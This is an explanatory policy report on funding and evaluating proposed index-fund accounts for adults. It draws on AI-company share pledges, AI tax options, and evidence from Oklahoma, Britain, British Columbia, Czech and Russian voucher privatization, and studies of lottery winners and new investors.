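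About 20% of Anthropic's shares would go to public purposes, counting the founders' pledge and a program that matches employees' gifts, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. At the offering price, 20% would be worth between $220 billion and $300 billion, close to the cost of a $1,000 account for every adult. That makes these shares a sensible place for Cannon to look for money, but the money may not be available, because the donors have other causes and could not sell that many shares quickly without lowering the price.

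| Gift or pledge | Approximate value | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and Susan Dell | $6.25 billion | Mostly delivered |
| SpaceX, one share per active child's account | Up to $9 billion | Due in December |
| Elon Musk, one share per active child's account | Up to $9 billion | Due in June 2027 |
| Gwynne and Robert Shotwell | More than $250 million | Due in December |
| Tom Brown | Not disclosed | Planned |
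| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $55–75 billion | Recipients and dates undecided |
| Anthropic founders' 80% pledge | $120 billion | Causes and dates largely open |

### Donated shares and the donor's tax bill

This year the U.S. Treasury made it possible to donate large amounts of stock to children's accounts. On 2 July it announced that it would accept shares in public companies (*Treasury and IRS to Accept Philanthropic Stock Contributions for Trump Accounts*). Temporary rules followed on 30 September and last for three years.

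Mondaq's *Treasury Issues Temporary Regulations On Trump Accounts And Contributions* explains that only governments and charities can make these gifts, so a billionaire would normally give the shares to a charity first. As usual, every child in a class must receive an equal gift, and the class must have at least 5,000 members. The shares must be in a publicly traded US company and free of restrictions on their sale.

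An account generally has to keep the shares for five years or until the end of the year the child turns 17, whichever comes first. A ten-year-old who received a SpaceX share this December would have to hold it until December 2031, while a 15-year-old could usually sell at the end of 2028. Parents can't refuse the shares or sell them early, according to Financial Express' *Trump Accounts explained*. The rule protects the company from millions of small sales at once, but it also prevents children from selling their shares in that company during a crash.

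Such a rule would suit Innovation Accounts badly, because their holders are meant to own an index fund and have regular access to the gains. A donor could avoid the problem by giving shares to a charity that sold them and bought an index fund. Mueller (2026), in *Trump Account changes could take heat next year*, reported that a Democratic Congress might challenge the rules on individual stocks, and Democrats have since won both houses.

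Donating shares can save a founder a lot of tax. Suppose a founder has $100 million of shares that cost almost nothing. Selling them would usually incur $23.8 million in federal tax on the gain and leave $76.2 million. If the founder gave the shares to a public charity, nobody would pay that tax, and a deduction for their full value could save the founder up to another $35 million. The accounts would receive $100 million, while the founder could be only about $41 million worse off than if they had sold the shares.

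The Treasury would collect up to $59 million less than it would from a sale. If the founder had planned to keep the shares until death, the loss would be at most the $35 million in tax saved by the deduction, because heirs owe no income tax on gains from before they inherit. At that rate, deductions for a $5 billion pilot could cost the government up to $1.75 billion.

Most founders can't use the whole deduction at once. Donors who give appreciated stock to a public charity can deduct up to 30% of their income each year and carry any unused deduction forward for five years. A founder with an annual income of $50 million could deduct at most $15 million a year, or $90 million over six years. Someone like Musk, whose wealth is far larger than his usual taxable income, might never use most of the deduction.

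Gifts to Innovation Accounts also may not be deductible at all. The temporary rules treat gifts to the children's accounts as serving a charitable purpose, but they don't cover accounts for adults. Charities can help people who are poor or have lost their jobs, but a charity that gave $5,000 to any adult, however rich, might not meet the usual requirements. A privately funded pilot would therefore have a much safer legal basis if it chose low-income or displaced workers, which would also be a better use of the money.

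### Taxing AI

Congress could pay for the accounts with a new tax on AI companies or their customers. The tax would raise cash that the program could invest in any index, whereas Sanders's levy takes shares from existing owners.

The largest estimate is for a token tax, a charge on the use of AI. The investment firm Bridgewater calculated that a 35% rate could raise as much as $600 billion by 2030, according to *美国左右两翼第一次握手，目标直指AI巨头的股权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. That would pay for the $1,000 accounts twice over, but cover less than half the cost of the $5,000 ones. *Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) favors charging the tax at the point of sale, because a country can then tax AI that its residents use even if the model runs abroad.

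Applying a token tax to businesses could do a lot of damage. Suppose a bakery could spend $100 on AI and save $120 in other costs. A 35% tax would raise the price to $135, so the bakery would not buy it. The economy would lose the $20 saving, and the government would collect nothing. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, therefore recommend limiting token taxes to final consumers while people remain the economy's main consumers. Such a tax would raise much less than one that businesses also paid.

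Korinek and Lockwood prefer taxing exceptional profits to taxing the ordinary return that persuades people to invest. If a developer needed to earn $10 billion a year to justify building its data centers and earned $25 billion, a 50% tax on the extra $15 billion would raise $7.5 billion, and the developer would still have built them. But investors accept many failures in the hope of one huge success, so a tax on the winners can discourage investment unless the government also shares the losses.

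A third approach is to charge companies that replace workers. In January, New York Democrats proposed a 2% surcharge on certain companies that lay people off because of AI, with the money going to retraining or unemployment insurance. Such a surcharge would give employers a strong reason to blame layoffs on something else. A tax on exceptional profits looks like the better source for a permanent program, since it would raise the most when AI companies did unusually well and would not require anyone to prove why a worker lost a job.

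## What happened when people were given accounts or shares

No government seems to have given every adult an index fund account like the one Cannon proposes. The nearest precedents are accounts for newborns in Oklahoma and Britain, and shares that British Columbia, the Czech Republic and Russia gave to adults. Two studies, from Sweden and England, show what happens when adults who have never invested win money or start to hold shares.

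### Oklahoma's $1,000 for newborns

The best evidence on seeded accounts comes from SEED for Oklahoma Kids (SEED OK), an experiment that the Center for Social Development at Washington University in St. Louis began in 2007. Researchers picked 7,328 of the state's newborns at random, and the caregivers of 2,704 agreed to take part (Huang, Sherraden and colleagues, 2024, *Child Development Accounts and the SEED for Oklahoma Kids Experiment*). The researchers then randomly assigned 1,358 of these children to get an account and the other 1,346 to get none. The two groups should have been alike in every other way, so any later difference too large to be chance is probably due to the program.

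The state treasurer automatically opened each account in Oklahoma's tax-favored college savings plan and deposited $1,000. *Effects of Child Development Accounts on Parent–Child Educational Engagement and Children’s Hope* reports that only one mother opted out, for religious reasons. The state owns the account and will send the money only to a college or training program. The researchers also offered families $100 to open a second account of their own, matched the savings of poorer families for four years, and mailed out regular statements and a T-shirt that read "Future College Graduate".

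Huang, Sherraden and colleagues (2026) report in *Wealth Building and Child Development* that after 17 years, practically all the children with the automatic account still had money in the college plan, compared with 5% of the control group. The first number was bound to be high because the state opened the accounts and nobody could empty them. The 5% is more informative because it shows how few families join a savings plan when they have to sign up themselves.

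Some parents also saved more. Huang, Beverly and colleagues (2021) reported in *A Long-Term Experiment on Child Development Accounts* that by the end of 2019, 18.3% of the children with automatic accounts had a second one that a parent had opened, compared with 3.6% of the control group. The $100 offer and the matching money must explain part of that difference. The average child in the program had $3,243 in the plan, $2,291 more than the average control child's $952, but most of that gap was the original $1,000, which had grown to $1,902. Everything else, including extra family saving, the matches and a later top-up for half the children, came to less than $400 per child.

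*Financial Facts* (Clancy, Beverly and colleagues, 2022) reports that the deposit had grown to about $2,300 by the end of 2021. That works out to about 5.5% a year, from a mix of stocks and bonds.

#### Parents' hopes

There is only fairly weak evidence that these accounts change how families think about the future long before anyone spends the money, as supporters expect. In a 2020 survey, mothers in the program had about 37% higher odds of expecting their child to go to graduate school, and their children had slightly fewer behavior problems. But most of these results met only a loose statistical standard, which about one in ten comparisons would meet by chance if the accounts had no effect. The results also come only from mothers who answered before the pandemic. *The Long-Term Impacts of Child Development Accounts on Parental Educational Expectations* (Sun, Huang and Sherraden, 2025)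 included everyone who responded and found that the difference in expectations was no longer statistically significant, though it still found better preparation for college.

The experiment may be too small to settle the matter. The researchers put the typical effect in an earlier survey at around 0.1 standard deviations, similar to that of the preschool program Head Start. About two-thirds of the mothers answered in 2020, or roughly 900 in each group. The standard error of a difference between groups of that size is √(1/900 + 1/900), or about 0.047 standard deviations, so a true effect of 0.1 would be barely distinguishable from zero. Michael Sherraden, who leads the work, proposed such accounts in 1991 and has promoted them since.

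The children began turning 18 in 2025. In the first year, 150 of them sent $349,550 to colleges and trade schools, an average of $2,330 each and usually the full balance, according to *Oklahoma Gave Babies $1,000 In 529 Plans* (Farrington, 2026). Rich and poor families used the accounts at about the same rate, which is unusual for college savings. The researchers do not yet know whether the accounts led more people to enroll. They will study that in the next survey, according to WashU Brown School's *CSD receives grant for next phase of SEEK OK study*.

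The finding on automatic enrollment applies best to American adults, since a government could open accounts from tax or Social Security records much as Oklahoma did from birth records. The findings on parents apply poorly, because a mother has 18 years to raise her hopes for her baby, while a 45-year-old who gets $1,000 is already well into a career and can withdraw the gains in two years.

### Britain's unclaimed accounts

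Britain's Child Trust Fund provided accounts for children born from September 2002 to the start of January 2011. The government paid £2.0 billion into 6.3 million accounts, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into Child Trust Funds* (2023). Most children got a £250 voucher, and those from low-income families or in local authority care got £500. Some received a second payment at seven. Holders could not withdraw the money until they turned 18, but could then spend it on anything.

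Parents chose where to invest the voucher. If they had not used it within a year, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, opened a default "stakeholder" account, which spread the money across a range of investments and could charge up to 1.5% a year, according to Which?'s *Over 750,000 child trust funds are unclaimed*. If the investments returned 7% a year before charges, £250 would grow to about £845 over 18 years with no fee, but to only about £655 with the maximum fee. Trump Accounts have a lower fee limit of 0.1% a year.

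HMRC had to open 28% of the accounts itself. Without that default, those children would have missed out, at least at first. But many of them have since lost track of the money. By April 2026, about 3,784,000 accounts had matured and 827,000 (22%) of them were unclaimed (Yurday 2026, *How to find a Child Trust Fund*). The unclaimed accounts held an average of £2,310, or about £1.9 billion in total.

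Which? cites an analysis by the Share Foundation, a charity, that found HMRC had opened 61% of the unclaimed accounts. If HMRC opened 28% of the accounts that have matured so far, nearly half of those it opened remain unclaimed, compared with about one in eight of those parents opened. People given an asset by default may never find out they have it, and the people the default helps most are the most likely to lose the asset.

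Time and publicity help people claim their accounts. In April 2021, seven months after the oldest holders turned 18, 45% of matured accounts were still unclaimed. HMRC now runs a free online search, which almost 500,000 people used in the nine months to August 2026, according to its *Almost 3 million young adults are ‘quids in’*. Yurday reports that some young people have paid firms £400 (about a sixth of an average unclaimed balance) to do the same search.

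The official figures don't show how many people kept the money invested. HMRC counts an account as claimed whether the holder spent the balance, reinvested it, or did nothing while the provider moved it into an Individual Savings Account, a tax-free account for adults. Accounts that left the scheme in 2024–25 held £3,203 on average, and unclaimed ones £1,980, according to *Commentary for Annual savings statistics* (2025). A likely reason is that relatives who paid in also remembered the account existed.

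Family or friends added money to 37% of the accounts between 2005 and 2010. Every eligible child had an account, so there is no control group to show whether those families would have saved the money anyway. More than a decade after the scheme closed, the National Audit Office was still asking HMRC to find out how the scheme had affected young people's savings.

Adults should be easier to keep track of than babies because most have bank accounts and tax records, and regular withdrawals would remind them that the money is there. But some adults move often, have no bank account and don't file tax returns, and they are probably less likely than most to own shares. A similar problem already exists in the American children's program, where most of the automatically opened accounts were unclaimed in late November.

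### British Columbia's free shares

In 1979 the Canadian province of British Columbia gave its residents shares in the British Columbia Resources Investment Corporation, which held forestry companies that the province had taken over, shares in a gas pipeline company, and land for oil and gas exploration. Premier Bill Bennett wanted to get the government out of these businesses and encourage residents to own part of their province, according to BCBusiness' *1970s*. Each eligible resident could get five free shares valued at C$6 each, or C$30 in total (about $100 in today's money).

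Residents had to apply, and about 2 million did, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The 'privatization' of a British Columbia corporation*, or roughly three-quarters of the population. By comparison, only about one in four eligible American children have received the federal $1,000, though that deposit is worth much more. People will fill in a form for a small gift if enough of them hear about it. Bennett's government mailed every household a letter and set a deadline three months later, and people across the province were talking about the giveaway.

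Residents could also buy up to 5,000 more shares each, according to North Shore News (1979), and the government encouraged them to do so. The company later bought mines and logging operations and invested in North Sea oil. In 1981 The Christian Science Monitor suggested it might become a model for other governments. By May 1995 the shares were almost worthless, according to BCBusiness' *The Turbulent 70s*.

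Someone who took only the free shares lost none of their own money, but someone who bought another 500 lost up to $3,000, depending on when they sold. This is a danger for any program that uses a small gift to introduce people to investing, because a first-time investor may take the government's choice of shares as a recommendation.

Nobody seems to have counted how many people kept their shares. Counting would have been difficult because the free shares came as bearer certificates, which belong to whoever holds them, so a resident could sell one without leaving a record. Under British Columbia's *Resource Investment Corporation* (1979), the law that set up the company, bearer certificates did not count as voting shares, so the residents who held them had no say in the company's purchases. When an opposition member objected, the minister replied that giving all the recipients a vote would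 be administratively impractical, according to the debate in the Legislative Assembly of British Columbia's *1979 Legislative Session* (1979).

An index fund would have protected them from most of the loss. The warning applies much more directly to gifts of a single company's shares, like the SpaceX shares Elon Musk has pledged to American children.

### Vouchers in the Czech Republic and Russia

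After communism, several governments used vouchers to hand state-owned companies to the public. The Czech program let every adult buy a book of vouchers for 1,000 crowns, about $35, and bid for shares in 1,849 companies. About 6 million people became shareholders, according to The Moscow Times' *Share Program Ends*.

Most of them never chose a company and instead let private investment funds bid for them. Svejnar and Singer found that in the first wave of the program, in 1992, the public gave these funds 72% of all the voucher points. The 13 largest funds got 56% of those, so they controlled about 40% of all the points. Handing over the points was a sensible way to spread risk, since few people could judge hundreds of companies that had never had to make a profit. But the best-known funds, Viktor Kožený's Harvard funds (unconnected to the university), also attracted people by promising them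 ten times the price of their vouchers after a year and a day. A Czech court later convicted Kožený of fraud.

By 1996 about 15 funds owned two-thirds of the shares on the Prague Stock Exchange, according to IR Impact's *Governance Czech-Up* (1996). Millions of people shared ownership, but a few fund managers had control. The law limited how much of any one company a fund could own. If a fund with a 20% stake spent money to turn a company around, other shareholders collected 80% of the gain. The managers earned fees from the fund whether or not the company improved, and could sometimes make more by selling a company's assets cheaply to their friends. Each of the fund's investors had too little at stake to stop them.

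These abuses damaged trust in the stock market, and many funds closed or turned themselves into holding companies, as Pistor and Spicer (1996) found in *Investment Funds In Mass Privatization And Beyond*.

In Russia, insiders took control more directly. Citizens could sell their vouchers for cash, swap them for shares or put them in a fund, and many who were short of money sold them. According to *Voucher Privatization Funds in the Russian Federation*, about 500 active funds collected 23.2% of the vouchers but ended up with a much smaller stake in the companies. Its figures imply a stake of about 6%. Managers, workers and the state held far more, partly because the rules let managers and workers buy shares in their own company on special terms.

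We have no good count of how quickly people in either country sold their shares. Speed was not the main problem, though, because Czechs who kept their shares for years had no more control than those who sold in the first week.

Cannon's plan would avoid most of this. Her accounts would buy shares in companies that publish audited financial statements and have large shareholders watching them, and $270 billion would buy only about 1% of the companies in the Nasdaq-100. An index fund manager also has little discretion to abuse. But small shareholders would still rarely supervise whoever manages their money, so the limits on fees and voting would have to be in the rules from the start.

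### Would people buy shares if they had the money?

A study of Swedish lottery winners suggests that very few people would buy shares if a government gave them cash in the hope of creating more shareholders. Joseph Briggs, now the Goldman Sachs economist who studies AI and layoffs, co-wrote the study.

Shareholders differ from other people in income, education and other ways, so comparing the two groups can't show the effect of money alone. A lottery avoids this problem because chance decides who wins how much. In *Windfall Gains and Stock Market Participation*, Briggs, Cesarini and colleagues (2021) found that winning $150,000 raised the probability of owning shares by 12 percentage points among people who had owned none. It had no discernible effect on whether existing shareholders continued to own shares.

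Of every 100 non-investors who won a sum that would change most people's lives, only about 12 bought shares because of it. If the effect were proportional to the prize, $1,000 in cash would lead about one non-investor in 1,250 to buy shares, or around 90,000 of the 113 million American adults who own no stock. The true number could be somewhat higher or lower, since nobody tested whether prizes that small lead people to buy shares, but it would surely be a tiny fraction of the number of people automatic accounts could turn into shareholders.

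Economists usually explain why some people don't own shares by the fees, time and trouble involved in starting to invest. These should hardly matter to someone with $150,000 to invest. A standard model of lifetime saving built by Briggs and colleagues predicted far more new shareholders than they observed, even when they assumed that starting to invest cost as much as $31,000. According to the earlier working paper by Briggs, Cesarini and colleagues (2020), procrastination did not seem to explain much of the gap either. Pessimism fitted better, as many of the winners seem to have expected poor returns from shares.

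This partly supports Cannon's case. If people avoid shares because they underestimate the returns, they could learn that the returns are higher than they thought from an account that starts with a free index fund, without risking their savings. In the working paper, the winners who started investing seemed to stay in the market, so ownership may last once it begins.

But the same pessimism suggests that many holders would sell as soon as the rules allowed. Someone who has $150,000 in the bank and has chosen not to buy shares has no obvious reason to keep $1,000 in them, unless the account changes their mind or they never get around to selling. Preferring a savings account can also be reasonable for someone who expects to need the money soon or would lose sleep over a 30% fall, even if shares do better on average.

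The results could differ in the United States, where pensions depend more on the stock market than in Sweden. Lottery players may also differ from other people in their attitude to risk, though presumably they are more willing to take it.

### Does owning shares change people's politics?

Brad Gerstner hopes the children's accounts will turn their owners into capitalists. *How financial markets shape social values and political views*, by Yotam Margalit of Tel Aviv University and Moses Shayo of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, describes an experiment in England that tested a similar idea on adults. Margalit and Shayo recruited 2,700 people, 60% of whom had never invested in the stock market. They gave participants money to invest over six weeks and randomly assigned them to different conditions to separate the effect of holding shares from other influences.

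Investing in shares moved people to the right on economic questions. They put more weight on merit and personal responsibility and less on equality, according to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, published by the European Union, which funded the project. They also became less favorable to taxing investment gains and regulating markets, and more favorable to letting people invest in the stock market part of the national insurance contributions that pay for state pensions. UnHerd (2019) reported that views on unemployment benefits did not change. The rightward shift was larger among people who had started on the left.

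Investment returns made little difference, which suggests that people were not just protecting their own money. If the experience of investing changes people's sense of what is fair, an Innovation Account might have that effect even if it is too small to give its holder a financial reason to oppose taxes on AI companies.

This is awkward for people who support both accounts and large taxes on AI profits, because giving every adult an account could slightly reduce support for the taxes that would pay for anything bigger. Gerstner would presumably consider that reduced support a success.

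Six weeks is a short time, though, and the participants had new money to invest and a reason to pay attention. Someone whose index fund needs no decisions might look at it only once a year. On the other hand, an account could last for decades, and a crash in its second year might lead holders to different conclusions from those the participants drew. The study is good evidence that owning shares can change opinions, but it is a poor guide to how much 270 million passive accounts would change them.

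### Taking it up, keeping it, and being changed by it

Whether people take up the asset depends mostly on how a program enrolls them. Automatic accounts reached nearly every child in Oklahoma, and a program in British Columbia reached most residents with a simple form and a deadline. Giving people cash creates very few shareholders.

It is much harder to tell whether people keep what they are given. The Oklahoma accounts lasted because nobody could withdraw the money, and the British ones lasted partly because their owners had forgotten them. Where people were free to sell, as in British Columbia and Russia, nobody kept good records. None of these cases shows how long American adults would hold an index fund that they could partly cash out every two years.

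There is little evidence on the outcomes Cannon cares about, and no study here measured whether an account helped an adult retrain, start a business or find a better job. Alaska's dividend had no detectable effect on the share of people with jobs, but it is a yearly payment that people can spend immediately. Opinions may be easier to change than careers, since opinions in England shifted within six weeks.

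Cannon's proposed pilot could fill both gaps if its organizers chose the holders by lottery. They could let one group withdraw everything at any time, let another withdraw only the gains, and give a third $5,000 in cash. With 20,000 people answering surveys in each group, the standard error would be 0.01 standard deviations, less than a quarter of Oklahoma's. The accounts and cash for these 60,000 people would cost $300 million, and the test would not require opening a million accounts.
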